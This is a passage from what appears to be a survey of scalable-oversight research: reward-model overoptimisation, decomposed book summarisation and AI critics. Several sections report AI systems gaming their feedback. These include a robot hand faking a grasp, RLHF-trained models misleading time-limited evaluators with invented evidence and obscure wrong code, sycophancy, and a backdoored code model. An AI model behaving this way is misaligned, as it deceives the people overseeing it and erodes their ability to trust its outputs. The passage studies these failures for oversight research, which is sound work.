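Earlier work did not find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of responses at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

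Growth of this kind slows quickly. By the formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. The curve also fits well from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold of 2,000 may apply only to the older models.

The mathematical argument behind the formula treats the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. The best of n random draws is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so even perfect use of the comparisons cannot do much better than that. The full limit is:

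gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 0.01. With M = 10,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 5.3, so allowing a divergence above 5.3 cannot raise the limit. With a million comparisons, the figure is about 9.9, so collecting 100 times as many labels less than doubles the distance that the policy can usefully move.

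The formula still fitted, though slightly less well, when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The judge was still simulated, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They suggest testing human preferences and trained policies next.

### Remedies for an unreliable reward model

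**Larger reward models.** Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With the real labels in the Reddit comparisons, doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

In the 2022 experiment, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the result might not hold for more capable ones.

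**Pooled reward models.** Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. A response that exploits an error in one model may not score well on the others. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that found a benefit, Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). Eisenstein and colleagues write in their title that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Pooling cannot remove an error that all the models share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some.

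Developers can stop training early, near the peak of the gold score. This prevents the later decline but does not raise the peak. Developers also need some gold judgements to locate the peak, since the proxy score keeps rising past it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

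**Fresh labels during training.** Repeating the cycle of comparisons and reward-model training corrects the reward model on the kind of outputs the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1 (again invented values). With a single reward model, the gold score peaks at 0.74, when d = 7.4. Retraining the reward model halfway adds 0.1 × 7.4 × ln 2, or about 0.51, for a total of 1.25. This is a prediction that assumes α and β stay the same at each stage and the distances add up, and it must fail when k becomes very large. Later experiments with expert feedback on stories and research plans also rely on this kind of repeated correction.

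### When people approve the wrong output

Gao and colleagues treat the gold judge as correct in all their results. They say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Their example is a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp a ball from human feedback. The evaluators watched videos, and the hand learned to place itself in front of the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. A reward model that predicted these evaluators' choices perfectly would have rewarded the same trick.

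Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could check evaluators' judgments against them.

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and about 34 hidden tests determined whether it was correct. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

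Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the programs. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward matched individual evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched each other.

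| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only the questions and problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the errors were. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

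After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more plausible invented evidence, and its incorrect programs were harder to read. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors than before, so a few gullible people did not account for the results. The evaluators had not become careless either, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

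Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself. The study covers only two tasks and one level of evaluator skill, and evaluators only judged whether answers were correct. It doesn't show how well people would do with more time, or if they could mark individual steps as doubtful.

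### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the original paper's published code and found undisclosed problems. During reinforcement learning on questions about a passage, the code cut the passage off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88% of the examples then lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given any of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be correct, and the reward model could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

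When Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with general chatbot preferences, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the passage for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased.

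Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that training software commonly cuts off text and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who do not have time to check a long source.

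The second argument reasonably describes some human oversight, but the evaluators in the experiment did have the passage. The critique makes the question-answering results weak evidence about well-designed RLHF, in which the policy is given the information it needs to answer correctly. It does not show that evaluators would no longer be misled. Chandna and colleagues' improved policy still answered incorrectly 28% of the time, and they did not repeat the human study to measure how often people would believe the wrong answers.

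The programming result has held up better, although the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues thought this could explain part of the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' reactions. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, supports the general concern. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update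 in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

### Why more labels do not correct the evaluators

More comparisons help a reward model predict people's choices. If people accept 65% of the wrong answers they see, another 100,000 judgements from the same people under the same time limit will only give a more precise estimate of that 65%. Larger or pooled reward models have the same limitation, since they also learn what people approve of. New labels may be less accurate than the old ones, because they cover outputs from a policy whose errors have become harder to spot.

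Early stopping could limit the damage, but developers would need to know when to stop. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, the labellers' own preferences showed that the summaries were getting worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval kept rising, and only the answer key and hidden tests showed that the outputs had not improved. Developers therefore need a better judge for at least some outputs, such as an expert, an evaluator with more time or one given written critiques.

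Another possible remedy is to look for signs of deception inside the model. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

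Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for the evaluators' mistakes mathematically. They assume that a person values certain features of what an AI system does, and that the total value of its behaviour is a weighted sum:

true value = Σ (how far each feature is present) × (how much the person values it)

feedback = Σ (how far the person believes it is present) × (how much the person values it)

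In this example, an evaluator's values stay the same and only their beliefs about what happened can be wrong. Suppose the evaluator watches a video of a robot hand, believes it has grasped a ball and gives it 5 points. In a second video, the evaluator believes the hand has grasped the ball but also knocked over a cup, and gives it 2 points. Grasping the ball is therefore worth 5 points to the evaluator, and knocking over a cup −3. If the hand in the first video was only in front of the ball, ordinary training would still reward that behaviour with 5 points. A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could instead reward actual grasping and give the behaviour in the first video no points.

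This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If the evaluator thought a cup fell in every video where they believed the ball was grasped, the feedback would reveal only the combined value of the two. Lang and Forré show that the feedback is enough to recover the true values fully when the beliefs behind it cover, in a precise linear sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

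Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and contains no experiments with people. In practice, a developer would not have a complete list of the features an evaluator cares about, but Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to include the true one. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The developer would also need to know what the system had done, which is often the hard part when an output takes too long to check.

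## Summaries of whole books, judged piece by piece

A person without time to check a whole output can often still check part of it. Task decomposition therefore splits a task into parts small enough for a person to do or judge, then builds the full result from them. Wu and colleagues tried this on summaries of entire novels, using GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their method combines RLHF with two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

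### The ideas behind the method

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do better than one copy alone, so the model trains to imitate their combined answers. The person then uses the improved model in the next round, and the questions it can answer gradually get harder.

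Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. People may judge such designs poorly, and data on how well they work would arrive only after ten years. With helpers, a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split into narrower ones, such as how often the system will be out of service. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and they hope the model will learn these too.

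Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on five artificial problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one problem, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To answer a question about 12 shuffles, the algorithm asks where the item is after six, and then where an item in that position goes after another six. The algorithm can look up the result of a single shuffle. The model first learned to handle two or three shuffles, then larger numbers.

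On all five problems, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of those answers, while the algorithm had to demonstrate how to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem. But these problems can be split perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split real tasks. Even with perfect splitting, accuracy fell slightly with each level, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers at the level below.

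*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, applies a similar idea to judging. Developers train one AI system with ordinary human feedback, then use it to help people judge a second system on a harder task, and so on. For example, a system might help a person judge an AI-written fantasy novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. The jobs have to cover everything that matters, because the writing system could do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. The paper leaves open whether the helper's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the system it helps to train.

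Wu and colleagues' method is a simplified version of both proposals. Summaries of short passages help a person write or judge a summary of a longer stretch of the book. A fixed program splits the book, so the policy only has to learn to summarise.

### One book through the tree

The training books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. The program cuts a book of this length into about 200 passages, at chapter breaks or other gaps where it can, and the policy summarises each one. The program then joins each group of 10 to 13 consecutive summaries, the policy summarises the result, and they repeat this until one summary is left.

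| Level | Number of summaries | What the policy summarises | Length limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 |
| Second level | about 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 |
| Third level | about 3 | up to 8 second-level summaries | 384 |
| Whole book | 1 | the third-level summaries | 384 |

A few long books need another level of summaries, and a short work needs fewer. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a newsletter item, gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*. The play has 25,433 words. Summaries of 72 sections reduced it to 5,809 words, seven second-level summaries reduced those to 692, and the final summary had 116.

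A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense on its own. The policy therefore also receives its summaries of earlier text at the same level, as many as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it also has its summaries of pages 1 to 4. Including the original text of earlier pages worked less well, because the limit left too little room for it.

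At the lowest level, a labeller reads the passage and the earlier summaries, then either writes a summary or compares summaries written by the policy. At higher levels, the labeller reads lower-level summaries, usually written by a model, instead of the book. Labellers were told to judge a summary only against the text it was made from. If a passage summary names the wrong murderer, a second-level summary that repeats the name is accurate by this standard. The other criteria were much like those for Reddit posts, except that a good summary should also describe larger developments and themes where possible, not just list events. This addition mattered mainly at higher levels.

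Every step takes the same kind of input, a text to summarise and some earlier summaries, so one policy can do them all. The researchers first tried separate models for the two lowest levels, but a single model worked better.

The researchers began training on the opening passages of each book, because a labeller can't do much with a second-level task until the passage summaries are reasonable. They then added the first second-level summary, which they call the "first subtree" when taken together with its 10 to 13 passages. Finally, they drew tasks from the whole tree. They rewarded each summary separately, so the reward for a passage summary didn't depend on whether it contributed to a good summary of the book.

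### What the splitting saves

Labellers needed over an hour to write a summary of a whole book after the 12 hours of reading, a total of at least 780 minutes. They generally took 10 to 15 minutes to read a single piece of the tree and either write a summary or make a set of three comparisons. One summary of a whole book therefore took over 50 times as long as one piece. Wu and colleagues estimate that labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons.

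Other sources of book summaries are limited. Collections taken from published study guides typically cover only a few hundred well-known books. Having a labeller write several summaries of the same book would reduce the reading time per summary, but the researchers found it difficult to get summaries that really differed from one another.

The saving also grows with the length of the book, since a 600-token passage takes as long to judge in a long novel as in a short one. In exchange, the researchers gave up labels from anyone who knew the whole story. Nobody tested how well a policy would do with 2,000 whole-book summaries instead, though GPT-3 could not have read the books all at once anyway.

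To find out whether the method worked, the researchers still needed some judgements from people who had read the books. For the final evaluation, two labellers read and summarised each of 40 books. This took each labeller 13 hours per book, or more than 1,000 hours in total, before they rated anything.

### Demonstrations against comparisons

The Reddit experiment left open whether comparisons are better than demonstrations that take the same amount of labour, because its demonstrations came from Reddit users. Wu and colleagues had the same trained labellers produce both the comparisons and the demonstrations. To save time, they ran this test only on the opening passages of books, with the 6-billion-parameter model.

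A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, including the reading. A labeller who made three comparisons had to read the passage only once, so each comparison took about 1.8 minutes. From these figures one can estimate the hours behind each policy:

| Training data | Estimated labelling time |
|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours |
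| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours |

The policies in the first two rows were about equally good, so comparisons achieved the same result in roughly two thirds of the time. The policy in the last row was clearly better than the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations and took about a third less time. Additional demonstrations helped less and less, so after the first 10,000 or so, collecting comparisons was much more efficient.

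The comparison-trained policies had only one round of reinforcement learning, so more rounds might have widened the gap. But the test covers only the easiest level of the tree, where labellers could check a summary against the book itself, so it gives no direct evidence about the higher levels.

### How good the summaries were

For the main evaluation, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. GPT-3's training data predated these books, so the policy could not have memorised them. After reading a book and writing their own summary, the two labellers rated the policies' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better nearly 80% of the time.

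According to the paper's abstract, the summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. The results section reports percentages of summaries instead. Over 5% of the best 175B policy's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Each policy wrote three summaries per book, 120 in all, so 5% would be six summaries, which could come from as few as two books or as many as six.

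Human-written summaries scored about 6 on average, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). The policy therefore reached that score about one time in twenty, and its own average was well below it. A user also couldn't tell which summaries were good without reading the book.

The 175B policy's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* covers his health care law and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but it starts with his election in 2008. The best human summary starts with his childhood. A policy of the same size that had only imitated demonstrations did worse, and its best summary mentions a Laura who has breast cancer without explaining who she is. Across the 40 books, reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at 175 billion parameters, but the difference was smaller at 6 billion.

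The summaries of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* show how badly the method could fail. The narrator, Finn, dies in a car crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo, as a ghost. In one of the 175B policy's summaries, Mo dies in the crash and then appears at a wedding, and Finn's brother becomes the brother of another character. Labellers gave this summary 2 overall and 1.5 for accuracy, while the best human summary of the book got 6.3 overall. First-person novels rarely mention the narrator's name, so a policy that reads 600 tokens at a time could easily lose track of who is speaking.

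The researchers also used two existing benchmarks. One of them, BookSum, compares summaries with reference summaries by automatic measures. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, the 175B policy trained on the first subtree scored 43.2. The best earlier system scored 39.5, and a program that picked sentences from the book using the reference summary scored 46.6. The policy beat both on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare wording. These scores are for the joined summaries from the level below, because the final summaries were much shorter than the references. The researchers also couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the books in training.

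NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and film scripts. A separate model answered them using only the policy's summaries, and its answers scored 21.6 on a version of ROUGE, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier system. OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning about that system.

When the researchers asked GPT-3 the same questions without any summary, it did better than almost every earlier system, evidently from memory. The policy also used such knowledge in its summaries. In a version of a Harry Potter book with many of the characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters from the original trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. A test on famous books can therefore make a summariser look better than it is, which is a good reason to give more weight to the human ratings of new books.

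### How information gets lost on the way up

Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. If each level has a 90% chance of keeping an important fact and stating it correctly (an invented figure), then after four levels the fact has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of reaching the final summary intact.

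Labellers at the higher levels could not correct these errors, because they judged each summary against the summaries below it. Poor inputs also made their judgements less reliable, and they agreed with each other less when the text to be summarised was incoherent. The researchers would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as a guide and checking the original text when something seemed contradictory. They chose the simpler method because of GPT-3's length limit, and because the preferred one would have needed more programming and been harder for labellers.

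The policy's inputs also changed as it learned. Above the lowest level, it reads summaries that it wrote itself, so each round of training gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift. The changing inputs also had a benefit, since further training on passages alone generally improved ratings one level up. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much harm the shift did.

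Some errors come from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the policy had only the passage and reported that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". In a mystery novel, the policy may leave out a detail from an early chapter that turns out to matter only at the end.

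A summary of a whole book can miss a theme even when the model summarises every passage well. If two characters slowly grow to resent each other, each remark or look may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary. The higher-level summaries are written from the chapter summaries, so they leave out the resentment too, although a reader would call it one of the main themes of the book.

Labellers complained most often that the policy mixed up characters and credited them with each other's actions. They also found that it picked out unimportant details, was confused by flashbacks and gave too much space to the early part of a book. Many summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of *A Promised Land* never mentioned that Obama became president.

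Policies trained only on the first subtree did about as well on whole books as policies trained on the full tree. Full-tree training should have helped with some of these problems, because the policy then trains on the kind of summaries it has to work from near the top. Labels from the opening chapters were enough, and the harder labels brought no visible benefit. The last 175B policy trained on the full tree was even noticeably worse than the one before it.

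The researchers could not explain the decline. They had tuned the largest models very little because each run took so much computing power. Passages made up only about a third of the tasks in the last stage, compared with roughly nine tenths in a real tree, so the policy may have got worse at its most common task. But its ratings fell at every level, including those it had been trained on more. The researchers could not rule out chance or a bug in the training code.

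### Which tasks split well

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that real tasks could be split, because their method does not need an efficient split. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the parts of the task don't have to be independent. The copies also don't have the conflicting interests that make human teams hard to manage.

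The book tree has much less freedom than this. A fixed program cuts up the book, and the policy cannot ask about a puzzling sentence. If it could choose its own questions, it might ask what the characters in *Pride and Prejudice* were doing when the man asked for the woman's hand. Wu and colleagues expect learned splitting to solve some of these problems, but they doubt it would help with themes spread thinly over a whole book. They also say that it is still an open problem which tasks can be split at all.

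The policy had trained mostly on fiction, but its summaries of the six nonfiction books among the 40 had the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th highest average ratings. One plausible reason is that a chapter of history or argument often states its main point, while the importance of a scene in a novel may depend on events hundreds of pages away. With only six books, this is weak evidence.

Telling the policy what the final result is for, even at the lower levels, also seems to help. In a small trial, the researchers added a question from NarrativeQA to the instructions at every step and told the policy to answer it or else summarise whatever was relevant. By their own assessment, the final text clearly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries of the same kind. The policy has to write an ordinary summary without knowing which details someone will need later. However,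 answering questions this way requires the policy to go through the whole book again for each one.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) divides the errors of such systems into model noise, task noise and aggregator noise. Model noise arises if a model gets worse as its input gets longer. Splitting the input adds task noise if the parts depend on each other, and aggregator noise if the partial answers are combined badly. On this account, splitting is worthwhile when it removes more model noise than the total noise it adds. The mistaken marriage proposal would count as task noise. When a book summary reads like a list of events, the cause is at least partly aggregator noise.

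Some of the models in that paper, including GPT-4o, accept inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the 2021 experiment. Developers using these models no longer have to split a novel to summarise it. But a human judge still needs 12 hours to read the novel, so there is still a reason to split the judging.

### Splitting the request

A newer use of decomposition helps people say what they want before a model starts work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied people who describe a website in ordinary language and have an AI system program it. Someone without technical training can't easily list everything the site needs, and can't check the finished code.

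Their system starts from a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and turns it into a tree of smaller decisions under five headings, from the product's purpose to its visual design. It asks the user questions about each decision. Users can answer most of these by choosing or ranking options, and they can also say they don't know or don't care. The system summarises the answers, revises the rest of the tree to fit them and moves on to the next decision. At the end, a strong model writes a requirements document, which tells programmers what to build.

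In one case, a real user wanted a tool to detect when a website was slow. The system asked how sensitive the alerts should be, what should count as slow and which regions mattered most. The user accepted the recommended option for the first two questions and asked for worldwide coverage. The resulting document included a suitable web interface but left out a command-line tool and a way for other programs to access the data, which were both part of the intended product.

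Zhou and colleagues used sandwiching to test the system on 37 cases based on real websites. For each case, a language model wrote a detailed requirements document to represent what the user really wanted. Another model scored the system's document by the share of these requirements it met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
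| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models, but the benefit varied widely. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 54%, which is Gemini's gain over free conversation. Gemini's gain over the coding tool was 19%, and Claude's was under 4%. The 54% figure also depends on how one combines the scores for the five parts of the document. A plain average would put it at about 31%.

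Nearly all the users in these tests were simulated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert and could see the target document, so it always had a definite intention to refer to, which real users often lack. In a separate check, human annotators answering the system's questions agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the simulated user matched their shared answers in only 68% of cases. The study had one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how other people would do.

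Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, penalizing it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 0.616 to only 0.629. The score reached 0.659 when the reward also included a comparison with the target document, which a real non-expert could not supply. The non-expert's reactions were useful for training, but most of the improvement depended on that comparison.

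Mistakes can build up in this tree too, because each answer influences the questions that follow. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding may grow as preferences accumulate, until the system settles firmly on something the user never wanted. They do not recommend the system for safety-critical work.

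## Written critiques that point judges to flaws

A model can help a judge by pointing out where to look, rather than by splitting a book into passages so that there is less to read. This model, the critic, reads an output and writes down a specific flaw, and the judge then checks only that claim.

Suppose a model writes this summary of a long newspaper article: "The town closed the Mill Street bridge in March after engineers found rust in two supports. Repairs will cost £2 million and finish in the autumn. Nearby shops have lost customers." Only the repair cost is wrong. In the article, the repairs will cost £9 million, and £2 million is the price of a temporary footbridge.

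Without help, a judge has to compare at least five statements with the whole article. A hurried judge might look for "£2 million", find it and move on. If a critic writes that the £2 million is for the footbridge and that the repairs cost £9 million, the judge can find both figures and confirm the error in under a minute.

RLHF assumes that judging an output is easier than producing it. Critiques also assume that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. A confirmed critique establishes that the output has a flaw, but a critic that finds nothing may have missed one.

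### Finding more flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested written critiques at OpenAI on topic-based summarisation, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text. In one example, the task is to summarise the setting of a story about a king. The model's answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, which is clear from the king's name, "Minecraft Steve".

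The researchers collected over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. They trained one model on several tasks at once by having it imitate people's work. It learned to write summaries, predict whether a summary had flaws, write critiques and predict whether a critique was helpful.

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of them also had eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. The summaries came from three sources:

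- the model itself;
- a person doing the task honestly;
- the same person deliberately writing a misleading summary with a flaw that was hard to detect.

Labellers who were helped by the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, and most of these came directly from the critiques. The extra flaws were mostly minor, but labellers also found more major and critical ones. The number of omissions they found increased more than the number of inaccuracies.

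A longer list could just mean that labellers were accepting bad critiques. So the people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaws they planted. They later checked whether the labellers found these flaws, and judged whether each new critique was valid.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
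| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid critiques barely changed, so labellers were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was fairly easy, taking around ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

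Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer and subtler flaws. Labellers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the strongest model's. Across the five models tested, critiquing ability improved faster than the flaws became harder to find. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was a general law. Their best model's critiques were still considerably less helpful than people's.

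### Noticing a flaw without stating it

A model may be able to tell that a summary is poor without being able to explain the problem to a person. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two summaries of the same text and choosing between them in two ways. In one, the model's own prediction of whether each summary had flaws decided. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person discarded the invalid critiques and judged how serious the others were. The summary with the less serious critique won. The difference in quality between the two sets of winners is the gap:

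gap = quality when choosing by the model's prediction − quality when choosing by its critiques

Suppose summaries average 5.0 out of 7 (invented figures). Choosing summaries by the model's prediction raises the average to 5.4, and choosing them by its critiques raises it to 5.2. The gap is 0.2, so the critiques give only half the improvement that the prediction does.

The gap was positive for topic-based summaries and did not shrink as models grew. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques did better than the model's prediction. The gap can be negative because the person discards bad critiques, so a model can suggest flaws it is unsure about.

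A positive gap might mean that the model cannot put a flaw into words or that it has learned not to mention it, and the measurement cannot distinguish the two. The model might also not know of any specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and predict a poor summary from that.

A model can also point out flaws that its yes-or-no prediction misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the tenth of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, a critic still caught the bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that training a classifier was not enough to find out what information a model has.

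### Critics trained on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, mainly aimed to train critics for real programming answers. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF. Most of the answers came from ChatGPT's training data.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They ran an existing critic on the edited program to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems. A reward model learned to predict their overall rankings, and the critic was trained to score highly on it.

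Inserting bugs helps because it is otherwise hard to know what a good critique should contain. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a talk that also covered this study, Leike explained that researchers may not know how good the original answer was, but the edited version is most likely worse. Contractors agreed more when they had a known bug to check against. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

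The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT came from the same pool of contractors. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs. Contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the human one more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think three causes together explain most of the difference. In order of importance, people wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of particular software libraries, for example), and some bugs were hard to spot.

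The preference for CriticGPT fell to 63% on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. Neither figure comes from a neutral test, because the critic had trained on the kind of bugs that were inserted, and a person had already caught all of the natural ones.

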